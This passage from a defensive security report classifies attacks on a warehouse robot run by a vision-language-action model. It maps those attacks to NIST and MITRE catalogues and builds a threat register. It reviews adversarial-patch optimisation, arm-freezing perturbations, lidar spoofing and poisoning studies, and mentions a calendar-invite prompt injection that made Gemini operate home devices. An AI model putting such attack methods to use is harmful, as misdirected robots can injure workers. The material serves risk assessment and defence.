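Techniques in ATLAS also have a maturity label: Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. Judging by their names, the labels seem to range from possible in principle, through shown by researchers, to used by real attackers. Physical Environment Access and Physical Countermeasures are both Demonstrated. Techniques that craft misleading inputs through mathematical optimisation are also Demonstrated, while changing an input by hand is Realized.

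Recorded incidents fit that pattern. MITRE describes a man who got past the identity checks of ID.me, a US verification service, by wearing the same wig in his selfie as in the photo on a forged driving licence. He filed at least 180 false unemployment claims and received at least $3.4 million. Vassilev and colleagues report a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 images that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images without using optimisation. An assessor who lists a designed sticker as a threat should therefore also list a cruder one, such as someone swapping two signs.

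Assessors need to check each label against the text of its entry. MITRE gives phishing with deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of a person's face or voice) the lowest label, Feasible, although the entry describes companies that lost large sums to it. An assessor who dropped every threat below Realized would miss some threats that criminals already use.

Techniques also have platform labels. The labels on the techniques discussed here are Predictive AI, Generative AI, Agentic AI and Enterprise, none of which is specific to robots. Filtering by label is risky for a VLA model, for the same reason as in NIST's scheme. Evade AI Model, Craft Adversarial Data and Insert Backdoor Trigger have only the Predictive AI label, whereas prompt injection is labelled Generative AI and Agentic AI. Physical Countermeasures is labelled Enterprise. The assessor has to search without a filter to find every step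 of the sticker attack.

The catalogue's categories of consequences are its weakest part for classifying threats to robots. MITRE divides External Harms (AML.T0048) into financial, reputational, societal and user harm, plus the theft of intellectual property. Bodily injury has no separate entry. The closest is user harm, which covers harm to individual victims, but its examples are financial and reputational. The worker in bay 13 also may not be using the robot.

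Some of the case studies involve physical effects. In one, researchers from the security company SafeBreach hid instructions in a calendar invitation. Google's assistant Gemini later read them and operated the victim's windows, boiler and lights. The physical effect appears only in the description of the case, so an assessor looking for such attacks will have to read the descriptions rather than search by harm class.

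### ESTM and EMB3D for firmware and hardware

The six register rows without a NIST identifier mostly concern embedded systems, which are small computers built into a device to run it. The warehouse robot has several, including the motor drives, the safety scanner and the Bluetooth chip. MITRE offers two more catalogues for embedded systems.

MITRE's *The Embedded Systems Threat Matrix™* (2025), or ESTM, also consists of tactics and techniques modelled on ATT&CK. Work on it began in 2020, when people assessing complex systems found that existing frameworks missed weaknesses specific to embedded computers, especially in aircraft electronics. The October 2025 release has 13 tactics and 218 techniques. In ESTM 3.0, the current version, MITRE emphasises tactics and techniques that suit any kind of system. ESTM would help trace how an intruder might get from a service port on the robot to the firmware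 of a motor drive.

EMB3D starts from the device instead of the attacker. The user lists the device's properties, looks up the threats that MITRE has linked to each, and checks whether the device is vulnerable or already has a mitigation. The four groups of properties are hardware, network services and protocols, software, and firmware. Version 2.0.2 appeared in June 2026.

This order of work suits the warehouse company, which knows its robot's parts better than it knows its attackers. It can make entries such as "has a Bluetooth radio" or "accepts firmware updates" without guessing who might attack or why. MITRE also recommends EMB3D to buyers, who can use the list of unmitigated threats to set requirements before signing a contract. The warehouse company could have asked about the Bluetooth interface before delivery instead of discovering it on a walk round the robot.

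MITRE's overviews of ESTM and EMB3D do not mention learned components. A VLA model would presumably count as software under EMB3D's four groups, so an assessor could record that someone might copy the model or replace it through the update channel. The sticker attack would be hard to classify because it changes no software and exploits no fault in the camera.

### Two schemes from robotics surveys

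Researchers who survey robot security have proposed their own schemes. Neupane and colleagues divide attacks into physical ones, which target the sensors, and digital ones, which target planning, control or the AI models. A third group, called "other", covers malware, ransomware and attacks on the network.

The layers help an assessor trace an effect through the robot. Tampered camera data can make a detector misclassify an object, which leads to a wrong path and then to mistimed motor commands. Neither NIST's identifiers nor MITRE's techniques describe this chain, which matters for a robot because the resulting movement can injure people.

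The two main groups, physical and digital attacks, overlap, however. Neupane and colleagues describe stickers that deceive a vehicle's object recognition as a physical attack, but they classify model evasion, which is what such stickers do, as digital. They also count flaws in image-processing software as physical because the software handles sensor data. One example is a memory error in OpenCV, a widely used image library, that an attacker can trigger with a malicious image file without being near the robot. An engineer who took the "physical" label literally would wrongly assume that the attacker needed physical access.

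*Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) classifies vulnerabilities by origin. Exogenous vulnerabilities come from outside the system, endogenous ones from within it, and inter-dimensional ones combine the two. The survey covers accidents as well as attacks, so it includes bad weather and worn joints alongside ransomware. By contrast, NIST's scheme excludes plain inaccuracy and design flaws that nobody exploits.

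That breadth is useful to a warehouse company, whose workers need protection from a torn sign as much as from a sabotaged one. The division between external and internal threats is less useful. Xing and colleagues classify data poisoning as exogenous (external) and supply-chain attacks as endogenous (internal). Harmful demonstrations from a contractor would therefore count as external and harmful weights from the model's publisher as internal, although the warehouse company controls neither. They also use crashes of Tesla cars as an example in both groups.

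The sticker is as hard to classify here as it is with the physical and digital groups. In a comparison of input attacks, Xing and colleagues assign adversarial attacks to the digital domain and sensor spoofing to the physical domain. Later they list adversarial patches, also called "sticker-pasting", among the sensor spoofing attacks on cameras. The visitor's sticker therefore counts as both an adversarial attack and sensor spoofing.

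### The sticker under every scheme

The table shows where an assessor would put the sticker in each scheme, and which facts the entry would leave out.

| Scheme | Where the sticker goes | Facts missing from the entry |
|---|---|---|
| AI 100-2, by Vassilev and colleagues | Predictive AI, deployment stage, integrity violation, testing data control, gray-box; evasion (NISTAML.022) | The attacker only has to reach a sign; an arm moves; someone may get hurt |
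| ATLAS, by MITRE | A sequence that includes AML.T0008.003, AML.T0041 and AML.T0015, with AML.T0048 for the harm | Which part of the robot moves; that the harm is an injury |
| ESTM, by MITRE | At most, a technique against the camera as an embedded device | The camera works correctly, and the error arises in the trained model |
| EMB3D, by MITRE | At most, a threat linked to the camera as hardware | The same, and also what the attacker knows about the model |
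| Layers of the robot, by Neupane and colleagues | Physical attack on the sensors, and also digital attack by model evasion | What the attacker knows; that the two entries describe one attack |
| Origins, by Xing and colleagues | Exogenous; adversarial attack, and also sensor spoofing | Whether the attacker acts before or after delivery, since exogenous also covers data poisoning |

NIST's entry contains the most information about the attack on the model. But a person who edits a stored image and a person who sticks paper on a sign both have "testing data control", and NIST classifies both attacks as NISTAML.022. The warehouse company needs to distinguish them, because its IT department has to act on the first, which requires a login, and its site manager has to act on the second, which requires a visitor's badge.

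None of the entries would mention that the safety scanner stops the wheels but not the arm, which is the most important fact in the case for the worker in bay 13. The assessor has to write this into the register, because it comes from the robot's design and a general catalogue could hardly contain it.

The flaw in Unitree's Bluetooth set-up gives nearly the opposite result. EMB3D and ESTM suit it well, because it involves a radio, a shared key and a script with too many privileges, but AI 100-2 has no identifier for it. Neupane and colleagues put hard-coded credentials under attacks on actuators, which they class as digital, and attacks on communication under "other". A company that adopted only one scheme would be able to describe either the sticker or the Bluetooth flaw well, but would have no class for the other.

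### The objection that the catalogues are arbitrary

An engineer could conclude from that table that the classes are arbitrary. Two surveys each put a single sticker in two classes. MITRE files stickers and laser pointers under Acquire Infrastructure, alongside web domains and cloud servers. If a threat's class depends mainly on the habits of whoever wrote the list, copying the list's identifiers into a register makes the work look rigorous without improving it.

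The objection holds for only some properties. A simple test is whether two assessors who agree on all the facts of an attack must also agree on its class. They must agree on when the attacker acted, what the attacker had to reach, and what the attacker knew, because these are facts about the attack. They can still disagree on whether the sticker is physical or digital, and more evidence would not settle the question, because the sticker is made of paper but the error occurs in a computation.

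Classifying threats by external or internal origin also fails the test, because the answer depends on where someone draws the system's boundary. The 5,000 demonstrations are internal for the robot's maker and external for the warehouse company. The scheme would work if every user first stated whose system they meant, but the two companies would then classify the same attack differently.

It also matters whether the answer to a classification question changes what the assessor does. The assessor questions the maker about its data if the attacker acted during training, but talks to the site manager if the attacker acts while the robot is in service. How much the attacker needs to know matters as well, because keeping a model secret cannot stop an attacker who needs no information about it. The assessor would do the same thing whether or not buying a sticker counts as acquiring infrastructure.

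An attack can have two values for one property if the register has room for both. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and testing data. Two assessors would therefore both record two stages for a backdoor, and the company would have two opportunities to stop the attack.

The objection still holds for coverage. The catalogues draw on published research and reported incidents, so they are most complete in the areas researchers have studied most. Ten case studies that MITRE added in June and July 2026 deal with office assistants, chatbots, coding tools, a photo app and downloaded models, and none involves an attack on a robot. Vassilev and colleagues describe their taxonomy as a starting point, not an exhaustive list. They counted more than 11,354 preprints on the subject between 2021 and July 2024, far more than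 any report could cover. If an assessor finds no class for a threat, the most likely explanation may be that nobody has added one yet.

The warehouse company can easily check whether it applies the classes consistently by having two colleagues classify the same ten threats separately and compare their answers. If they agree on the facts about a threat but classify it differently, the definition of the column where they differ needs rewriting.

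### Combining the schemes in the threat register

No scheme covers both the sticker and the Bluetooth flaw well, so the assessor needs to combine schemes. The assessor should start with the way in, who can use it and what access they need. These facts stay the same whichever catalogue the assessor consults later, and they already fill the first three columns of the register.

For each row, the assessor then asks whether the attack changes a learned component, misleads it or extracts information from it. If so, the assessor searches both the predictive and the generative half of the taxonomy and gives the row a NISTAML identifier. If the attack goes through a port, a radio, a service or firmware, the assessor assigns the row an EMB3D threat. Some rows get both. For example, someone who uses the Bluetooth flaw to replace the VLA model first attacks an embedded device and then carries out model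 poisoning, and the two steps need different controls.

ATLAS takes more work, because a single attack can involve half a dozen techniques. It is worth the effort for threats that the company wants to report to others, or where it needs to know at which step it could intervene. ESTM is also worth the effort when a threat passes through several embedded computers. A small company can leave both out at first and still have a usable register.

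The robotics surveys are more useful for their questions than for their classes. The assessor can follow an effect from the sensor to the motor, as Neupane and colleagues do. The VLA model merges the layers in between, so the register records only the part that receives the attack and the part that moves. The assessor can also ask, as Xing and colleagues do, whether an accident could have the same effect as an attack. A dirty or torn sign might also send the arm into bay 13, in which case the company would need protection against that movement even if no attacker ever came.

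The full register has these columns, filled in here for the sticker:

| Column | Entry for the sticker |
|---|---|
| Way in | The scene, through the cameras, to the VLA model |
| Who can use it | Visitors, workers, anyone in the aisle |
| Access needed | Within reach of a sign for a few seconds |
| Knowledge needed | Gray-box: the public weights, without the maker's fine-tuning |
| When the attacker acts | While the robot is in service, after preparation elsewhere |
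| Part attacked and part that moves | VLA model; arm |
| Goal | Integrity |
| Class | Evasion, NISTAML.022; no clear EMB3D threat |
| Steps and maturity | AML.T0041, Demonstrated; AML.T0015, Realized |
| Effect | The arm reaches into the wrong bay and may strike a worker; the scanner does not stop it |
| Accident with the same effect | A dirty, torn or misplaced sign |
| Controls that apply | Open until the assessor has checked them |
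| Evidence | None yet for this robot |
| Editions used | AI 100-2 of March 2025; ATLAS 2026.07 |

The evidence column keeps readers from inferring too much from the maturity labels. "Realized" means at most that someone has used the technique somewhere, perhaps against a system that isn't a robot. Only a test can show whether a sticker can redirect a particular robot arm in a particular warehouse.

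The editions matter because the catalogues change. In July 2026 alone, MITRE added a technique for tampering with the templates that turn a user's words into a model's input, and revised the entry on training data poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues also expect NIST to update their report. When a new edition appears, the assessor can check whether it has a class for any of the rows marked "none" in the class column. Until then, those rows stay in the register with their access, effect and controls filled in like any other.

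## Classifying attacks on what the robot senses

Two rows of the warehouse register concern signals that reach the robot from its surroundings: the scene in front of the cameras, and the light that returns to the lidar and the safety scanner. Surveys often call attacks on either one "physical". The term covers both attacks that make the sensor's reading false and attacks that leave the reading accurate but lead the model to a wrong conclusion, a difference that matters when choosing a defence.

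Sensor spoofing means feeding a sensor a false physical signal, such as light, sound or radio, so that its reading is wrong. Evasion means changing the input to a trained model so that the model gives a wrong output. Many evasion attacks use an adversarial patch, which is a printed pattern or textured object placed in view of a camera.

### Telling a false reading from a misjudged one

An assessor can start by comparing the reading with the scene. If the lidar shows a wall five metres away but the assessor measures twenty metres of clear space with a tape, the reading is false and the attack is sensor spoofing. If the camera image shows a sticker on the sign for bay 12 and a person in the aisle sees the same thing, the reading is accurate.

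The assessor can then show the recording to a colleague. The colleague still reads "12" in the image of the altered sign, so the error arises in the model and the attack is evasion. Given only the lidar's measurements, the colleague would also conclude that there is a wall, so that error is already in the measurements.

Another useful question is whether the attack would work on a robot with no learned components. False laser returns, for example, can mislead the mapping program that uses the warehouse robot's lidar. That program is not learned, so retraining the VLA model would not prevent the attack.

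Attacks that use light can fall into either class. If someone projects a pattern onto a bay sign, the camera records the lit sign correctly, and any error comes from the model. If someone shines a laser into the lens until the image washes out, the camera's reading is wrong. MITRE's catalogue puts laser pointers and stickers under one technique, so the technique's identifier is not enough to determine an attack's class.

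Some attacks belong to both classes. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on lidar, lists what a spoofer may control: the number of false points, their distance, their pattern and shape, and whether they can follow a moving vehicle. False points in the shape of a pedestrian would fool a person as well as a detector, so spoofing alone explains the false detection. If the points look like noise to a person but a trained detector reports a pedestrian, the attacker has both spoofed the sensor and evaded the model, and the register should include an entry for each.

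An object in view can also be a backdoor's trigger, and a sign can carry written instructions, which work as commands.

### Evasion as an optimisation problem

The basic form of evasion starts from one image and looks for the small change that does the most damage:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; J\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, written as a list of numbers for the brightness of each colour in each pixel, and $\delta$ is the change the attacker adds. The model is $f_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$ as before, and $y$ is the correct answer. The loss $J$ measures how far the model's output is from that answer, so a larger $J$ means a worse mistake. The expression under "max" limits $\|\delta\|_\infty$, the largest change to any single number in the image, to the budget $\epsilon$. With colour values from 0 to 255, a budget of 4/255 lets each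 value move by at most four steps, which people rarely notice.

In the white-box case, the attacker knows $\theta$ and can calculate which direction of change to the image increases $J$ fastest, take a small step in that direction, and repeat. This resembles training, except that the attacker adjusts the image instead of the parameters.

A sticker has to work from many positions, and it cannot change the wall behind the sign. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, therefore solved a longer problem:

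$$\min_{\delta}\; \lambda\,\|M_x\cdot\delta\|_p + \mathrm{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\Big[J\big(f_\theta(x_i+T_i(M_x\cdot\delta)),\, y^*\big)\Big]$$

The last term is the most important and measures the average loss towards $y^*$, the wrong answer the attacker wants. The attacker makes this loss as small as possible. $X^V$ is a distribution of images of the object at different distances and angles and in different lighting, which the researchers built from photographs and artificial transformations. Each $x_i$ is one image from it, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them.

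The mask $M_x$ contains ones where the sticker will go and zeros elsewhere, which confines the change to the sign's surface. The function $T_i$ turns and scales the sticker to match the sign in image $x_i$. In the first term, $\|\cdot\|_p$ measures the size of the change, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that size is penalised. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

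*VLAGuard* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) uses the same kind of average to design patches against VLA models. The transformations include rotation, scaling, perspective, lighting and sensor noise. A patch can do well on average and still fail completely at some distances. A robot passes through all those distances as it approaches an object, so the assessor needs the results for each one.

### Why a patch can work on an unfamiliar model

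An attacker without access to the target's parameters can design the patch on a surrogate, a model that stands in for the target, and then try it on the target. Researchers call this transfer. It can work because models trained on similar images for similar tasks tend to learn similar features, so a change that misleads one often pushes another towards a mistake. It fails when the patch exploits a peculiarity of the surrogate.

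*VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) finds that VLA models must locate the robot's own arm in the image before they can plan a movement. The models share this step even though they encode actions in very different ways, which ought to make it difficult to transfer an attack from one to another. In the paper's experiments, patches designed only to increase errors in the action came to resemble robot joints, and a plain picture of a robot arm worked better than several more sophisticated attacks. The paper's own patches suppress the model's response to the real arm and imitate an arm somewhere else.

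They designed patches with full access to one surrogate model and tested them in simulation on 12 others, which failed 63.68% of tasks on average. Earlier methods produced failure rates 43 to 45 percentage points lower, or roughly 18 to 21%. Yin and Zhang found that OpenVLA failed 23.2% of simulated tasks with no patch in view. The two sets of tests differ, but the comparison suggests that the earlier patches barely transferred to other models.

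The warehouse robot is an easier target for a transferred attack than an unrelated model, because fine-tuning with LoRA left the public weights frozen inside it. Yin and Zhang tested a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, which failed 97.7% of tasks with their patch and 3.2% without one. They present this as transfer, but they also assume the attacker has access to the target's gradients, the calculations that show which changes increase the loss, so the result doesn't show how well a visitor with only the public weights would do.

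### Road-sign stickers in the laboratory and on commercial cars

Eykholt and colleagues built a classifier that recognised 17 types of American road sign with 91% accuracy. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 combinations of distance and angle, up to 40 feet away. The classifier classified all 15 images as speed limit 45 signs.

They then filmed the sign with a smartphone on a car that approached at up to 20 miles per hour, and gave the classifier every tenth frame. The classifier labeled 84.8% of those frames as the speed limit sign. On the second classifier, similar stickers worked in 80% of the laboratory images and 87.5% of the frames from the car.

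The experiment became the standard example of an attack through a printed object, and it showed that a fixed pattern can still fool a classifier when the viewing distance and angle change. But the attackers had the classifiers' parameters, and they cropped each image to the sign by hand. With partly random cropping, the first classifier labeled only about 70% of images as the chosen sign, though it misclassified 90% overall. The experiment didn't use the car's own systems, so it doesn't show that a car would have driven past a stop sign.

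Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, investigated that question using four commercial car models from 2023 and 2024. They reproduced three published methods, including Eykholt and colleagues', and used two surrogate models to design stickers meant to hide stop signs and speed limit signs from the cars. They had no access to the cars' software, so this was a black-box test. They drove towards each sign at 5 miles per hour in an empty rooftop car park and repeated every test three times.

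Of 30 combinations of sticker, surrogate, sign and car, 28 failed all three times. The other two worked every time, both in stop-sign tests on the same car, and one of them used Eykholt and colleagues' method. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models. Three failures are weak evidence about any single combination, since they are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 63%, but 28 such combinations are much stronger evidence that the published attacks do not work generally on these cars.

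Wang and colleagues trace part of the gap to memory. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded to the missing sign. A car with this memory needs to recognise a sign only once on the way in, so a hiding sticker has to succeed at every opportunity. They express this as

$$\mathrm{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(f^{\,i}_{\mathrm{HA}}\big)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

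where SysHA estimates the chance of hiding the sign from the whole system. The distance $d$ over which the model can normally detect the sign is divided into $n$ segments, and $f^{\,i}_{\mathrm{HA}}$ is the share of frames in segment $i$ in which the sticker hides the sign. The car travels at speed $v$ and needs time $t$ to memorise a sign, so it has $d/(vt)$ opportunities in all, and each segment contains $d/(nvt)$ of them. The symbol $\prod$ means that the results for all segments are multiplied together.

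A low success rate in one segment can make the whole product low. Even in white-box tests, Eykholt and colleagues' method hid the sign in 56.8% of frames on average but in only 10% of those taken from 5 to 10 metres away, so the formula gives a system-level success rate of 6.6%. Memory lowers the success rate of hiding attacks but raises that of attacks that make a false sign appear, because these need to succeed only once. For another of the three methods, the estimated system-level success rate was 45.1% for hiding a sign and 87.6% for making one appear.

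Memory cannot fully explain the lower rate, because the one car without it resisted all six hiding stickers and the only car they fooled had it. The commercial tests also differed from the sticker experiment in the attacker's knowledge, the software and the measure of success, any of which could have lowered the rate.

### From misread frames to a wrong movement

A robot may likewise require several matching readings before it acts. Suppose a patch makes a detector misread each frame with probability 0.8, and the robot moves only after ten consecutive misreadings. If the frames are independent, the probability that a given set of ten all go wrong is

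$$0.8^{10}\approx 0.107$$

or about 11%. An attack that sounds reliable for single frames now fails nine times out of ten.

Consecutive frames are rarely independent, though, because they show the same patch from nearly the same place under the same lamps. In the extreme case, the conditions of a visit determine the result for every frame, so all ten frames are wrong on 80% of visits and right on the rest. The average error rate per frame is still 0.8, but the attack now succeeds on 80% of visits.

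A milder correlation also has a large effect. If each frame goes wrong with probability 0.98 on half the visits and 0.62 on the others, the average remains 0.8, and the chance of ten misreadings is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.98^{10}+0.62^{10})\approx 0.41$$

or 41%. Waiting gives the attacker further chances as well. Even with independent frames, the probability of ten consecutive misreadings somewhere in a series of twenty is about 32%. Wang and colleagues' product also treats the opportunities as independent, so it may understate what a hiding sticker could do on a day with favourable light. An assessor should therefore ask for the number of complete approaches that ended in a wrong action, in addition to the share of misread frames.

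The warehouse robot's VLA model has no rule about ten readings, and one misread image can spoil a whole action chunk. If a chunk lasts 0.13 seconds and the gripper moves at half a metre per second, a 45-degree error in direction takes it nearly 5 centimetres to one side before a new image can affect its motion, and that image may well contain the patch too.

### Patches that disrupt a robot arm

Directional errors of that size have occurred in simulation. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenVLA's movements with and without a patch. In the first frame after the patch appeared, most directions differed by 30 to 60 degrees.

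In earlier attacks, the attacker could use the robot's whole run to design a patch, including frames from after the patch was in place. Wang, Han and colleagues limit the attacker to a short opening stretch of the run. Their method uses those frames to find the region of the image that the model links most strongly to the words of the instruction. It then designs a single patch for that region, which stays the same for the rest of the run. The patch shifts the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and changes the arm's path.

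When the attack could use the first 30 frames, tasks failed 81.0% of the time on average across the four task sets of LIBERO, a simulation benchmark for robot arms. With only ten frames, they failed 58.7% of the time. The researchers then printed an 18-centimetre square patch and mounted it upright in front of a real arm with an overhead camera. Over 50 trials per condition, the arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% for putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% for moving a toy tiger between bowls.

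These results are the most relevant to the warehouse robot, but the 81.0% includes tasks that the robot would have failed anyway, and the physical trials compared the patch only with an empty workspace, so they don't show how much of the loss came from the patch's design. Yin and Zhang did test a random pattern in simulation, and it raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 23.2% to 49.5%, compared with 100% for their optimised patch. An ordinary poster or packing label might therefore disrupt a fragile model too, and the warehouse company should test for this.

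The knowledge an attacker needs also limits how far the results apply. Wang, Han and colleagues call their setting gray-box, but the attacker needs internal information from the model, and the opening stretch includes the robot's camera images, positions and actions. A visitor with a phone would have to approximate these by filming from the aisle and using the public weights. None of these studies tested that combination.

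All of these patches make tasks fail, but none of the studies shows a printed patch steering an arm to a place the attacker chose, such as the neighbouring bay. The evidence therefore supports the claim that a patch can make the arm move wrongly more strongly than the claim that it can make the arm reach into bay 13.

### Images that freeze the robot

*FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack meant to stop the arm altogether. Some VLA models end a sequence of actions with a special output, and OpenVLA has one that means "do nothing". The attack changes the camera image to make such an output the most probable, whatever instruction the user gives. To find a change that works across instructions, the researchers alternated between rewording a set of instructions to resist freezing and adjusting the image to freeze the model despite the new wording.

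The attacker knew the model's parameters but not the user's instruction. On images from the simulated LIBERO tasks, the attack froze OpenVLA in 95.4% of cases, SpatialVLA in 73.3% and π0 in 59.8%, an average of 76.2%. Random noise of the same strength froze OpenVLA in 8.3% of cases and never froze the other two. A frozen robot may look as though it has finished its job or is waiting for the next one, so staff may take some time to notice the problem.

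The attack that freezes the arm alters the entire image by at most 4/255 per colour value, rather than adding a patch. Eykholt and colleagues had already warned that a camera may not pick up changes this small. The attacker would therefore need to alter the image between the camera and the model, which on the warehouse robot means controlling the main computer. An intruder with that access could stop the motors without altering any images. The attack matters more for a robot that sends its images over a network to a model elsewhere.

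A printed patch might still freeze a robot, since robots often froze in the *AttackVLA* experiments. The assessor should keep "arm stops" among the patch's possible effects, but not apply the 76.2% figure to it.

### False readings from a lidar

A lidar times how long its laser light takes to return, and a spoofer can send false returns or suppress real ones. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) describes an attack that uses electromagnetic interference. The researchers mounted a common lidar on a vehicle moving at less than 10 kilometres per hour and tried to hide their own car from the vehicle's object detector. In five 40-metre runs, the detector missed the car in 436 of 500 frames (87.2%). In a second scenario, where the angle between the vehicles kept changing, it missed the car in 167 of 200 frames (83.5%) within a range of 4 metres.

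The 500 frames come from only five runs, so they are closely related, and the result does not mean that 87.2% of attempts would end in a collision. Four metres is close for an attacker on a road, but the range matters more in a warehouse, where a passer-by with a bag would ordinarily come that close to a robot in an aisle.

Other attacks target the robot's estimate of its own position. Many robots estimate their position by scan matching, which finds the movement that best lines up the latest lidar scan with earlier ones. In a physical test in *SLAMSpoof* (2025), false laser signals caused position errors of several metres on a ground vehicle. Adding false points worked best in simulation, but removing real ones worked better on the vehicle, because the spoofer could reach only 8 to 10 of the lidar's 32 layers.

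False walls that move towards and away from a robot's lidar can make it misjudge its position even in places with many walls and corners. Such places had seemed safe because the robot can match its lidar scans to so much real structure. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) tested the attack in simulations with 100 spoofer locations on each of three courses, counting it as successful if the position error reached 3 metres. The success rate averaged 87.2%, compared with 22.8% for a stationary false wall. The attacker had to know the robot's route and type of lidar but needed no access to its software.

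They also recorded real spoofing indoors, on a sensor rig resembling a mobile robot, and report success rates of nearly 100% for three positioning programs. Each rate comes from running a program 100 times with different random starting values, not from 100 separate laser attacks. The researchers do not give the distance between the laser and the lidar, so the experiment shows that the attack can work indoors but not at what range.

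### Defences and their measured limits

Adversarial training adds attacked images to the training data, with the correct answers, so that the model learns to resist them. However, the model may learn to resist only the attacks it has seen. Yin and Zhang tested an earlier version of this defence on OpenVLA. Tasks failed 66.8% of the time under the kind of patch used in that training and 96.6% of the time under their new patch. Without any defence, both patches made every task fail.

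Yin and Zhang's defence trains the image encoder to keep its attention on the regions that the original model uses when no patch is present. With a patch redesigned to beat the defence, tasks failed 25.9% of the time, compared with 23.3% with no attack. They report that in trials on a physical arm, the defence raised success under attack from 23.0% to 67.4%, though almost a third of attempts still failed. They designed both the attack and the defence, so independent tests would carry more weight.

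Simpler image processing helps very little. When Wang, Han and colleagues compressed the patched images before passing them to the model, the average failure rate fell from 81.0% to 79.2%. Blurring the images instead reduced it to 80.2%.

A certified patch defence offers a mathematical guarantee against patches up to a stated size. One design runs the model repeatedly on the same image, each time with a blank square covering a different part, using enough positions that at least one square must hide the whole patch. If every run gives the same answer, the patch cannot have caused it. The guarantee no longer holds if the patch takes up more of the image than the designers assumed, which a visitor can bring about by holding it closer to the camera.

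This defence is difficult to apply to a VLA model because two runs rarely produce exactly the same movement, so someone has to decide how much difference to accept. The repeated runs also add delay. π0 needs 73 milliseconds per chunk, so running it for 36 positions one after another would take about 2.6 seconds per decision. Neither Wang, Han and colleagues nor Yin and Zhang measured such a defence on their robots, so how well it would protect an arm is unknown.

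Sanity checks compare a reading or a planned movement with something the attacker has not influenced. Nagata and colleagues compare the robot's lidar-based position with an estimate from its motion sensors, which false laser returns cannot affect. When the two disagree too much, the robot ignores the lidar and relies on the motion sensors until the attack ends. In simulation, the check detected 97% of the errors that spoofing caused, and 96% of its alarms were correct.

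That 96% depends on how common attacks are. If half the test periods contained an attack, the figure implies a false alarm in about 4% of the clean periods. At that rate, staff in a warehouse where one period in a thousand contained an attack would see about 40 false alarms for every real one. The researchers add that the settings are hard to choose for an unfamiliar course. Motion sensors also drift, so the robot can rely on them for only a short time.

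Redundant sensors help only if the software treats disagreement between them as a warning. Two of the three positioning programs that Nagata and colleagues defeated combined lidar with motion sensors, but blended the data into one estimate without explicitly checking whether the sensors agreed. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks on vehicles, describes sequences of events in which a false lidar reading can lead to a collision. Several of these depend on the lidar dominating the combined result.

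A second camera protects less than it seems to, because both cameras can see the same patch and send images of it to the same model. Yin and Zhang's patch disrupted a physical arm that, like the warehouse robot, had one fixed camera and one on its wrist.

### The warehouse robot's sensing rows

The assessor can now split the two sensing rows into separate threats and fill in what the studies support.

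| Threat | Class | Access and knowledge | Possible effect | Evidence | Defence and its limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed sticker on a bay sign | Evasion, NISTAML.022 | Reach of the sign; public weights | Arm misses, or enters the wrong bay | Mixed results on road signs; no test of a sign redirecting an arm | Check the arm's target against the map; fails if the robot's position is wrong |
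| Printed sheet near the rack | Evasion, NISTAML.022 | Sheet in view; model information and a recording of the robot | Erratic movement, failed picks or a stopped arm | Physical success fell from 72% to 12% and from 58% to 8% | Protective fine-tuning; about a third of physical attempts still failed |
| Altered camera data that freezes the arm | Evasion, NISTAML.022 | Control of the main computer; model's parameters | Arm stops, perhaps holding a carton | 76.2% on simulated tasks | Protect the computer, and raise an alarm if the arm stops during a job; not measured |
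| False returns to the lidar | Sensor spoofing, no NISTAML class | Line of sight; type of lidar and route | Robot misjudges its position and drives the wrong way | Errors of 3 metres or more on an indoor rig | Compare with motion sensors; false alarms and drift |
| Interference with the safety scanner | Sensor spoofing, no NISTAML class | Probably close range; type of scanner | Wheels fail to stop for a person, or stop without cause | None for this scanner; a different lidar was vulnerable within 4 metres | Ask the maker for test results; not measured |

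The map check in the sticker's row is simple to add. The fleet server's job specifies bay 12 and the map shows where that bay is, so a small program can stop the arm if it heads for any other bay. That would protect the worker in bay 13 whether the cause was a sticker, a torn sign or an ordinary mistake. But the program depends on the robot's position estimate, and an error of 3 metres could be more than the width of a bay. An attacker who spoofed the lidar could therefore weaken the check, so the company should protect the position estimate before relying on it.

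The scanner's row has the weakest evidence and possibly the most serious effect. The experiments used general-purpose lidars, and a safety-rated scanner may have protection that those lacked. Nagata and colleagues expect lidars that vary the timing of their pulses to resist their attack. The assessor should ask the scanner's maker whether it varies its pulse timing and whether anyone has tested it against deliberate interference, because a safety rating for faults and accidents doesn't show that it can resist an attack.

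## Classifying attacks on training data and supplied models

A sticker misleads the warehouse robot only while it is in view. Two other rows of the register cover the 5,000 demonstrations and the original weights, files that existed before the robot did. An attacker who altered either could give the VLA model a lasting fault that nobody would find by inspecting the warehouse.

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Model poisoning means changing the model's parameters directly, or controlling the process that sets them. For an assessor, the useful difference is what the attacker must control.

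| Class | What the attacker wants | What the attacker must control | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | A model that does most tasks badly | Training data, often a lot of it | Someone scrambles the recorded actions in hundreds of demonstrations |
| Targeted poisoning | A mistake on chosen inputs that occur in normal work | Training data | Recordings show the arm reaching into bay 13 when the instruction names bay 12 |
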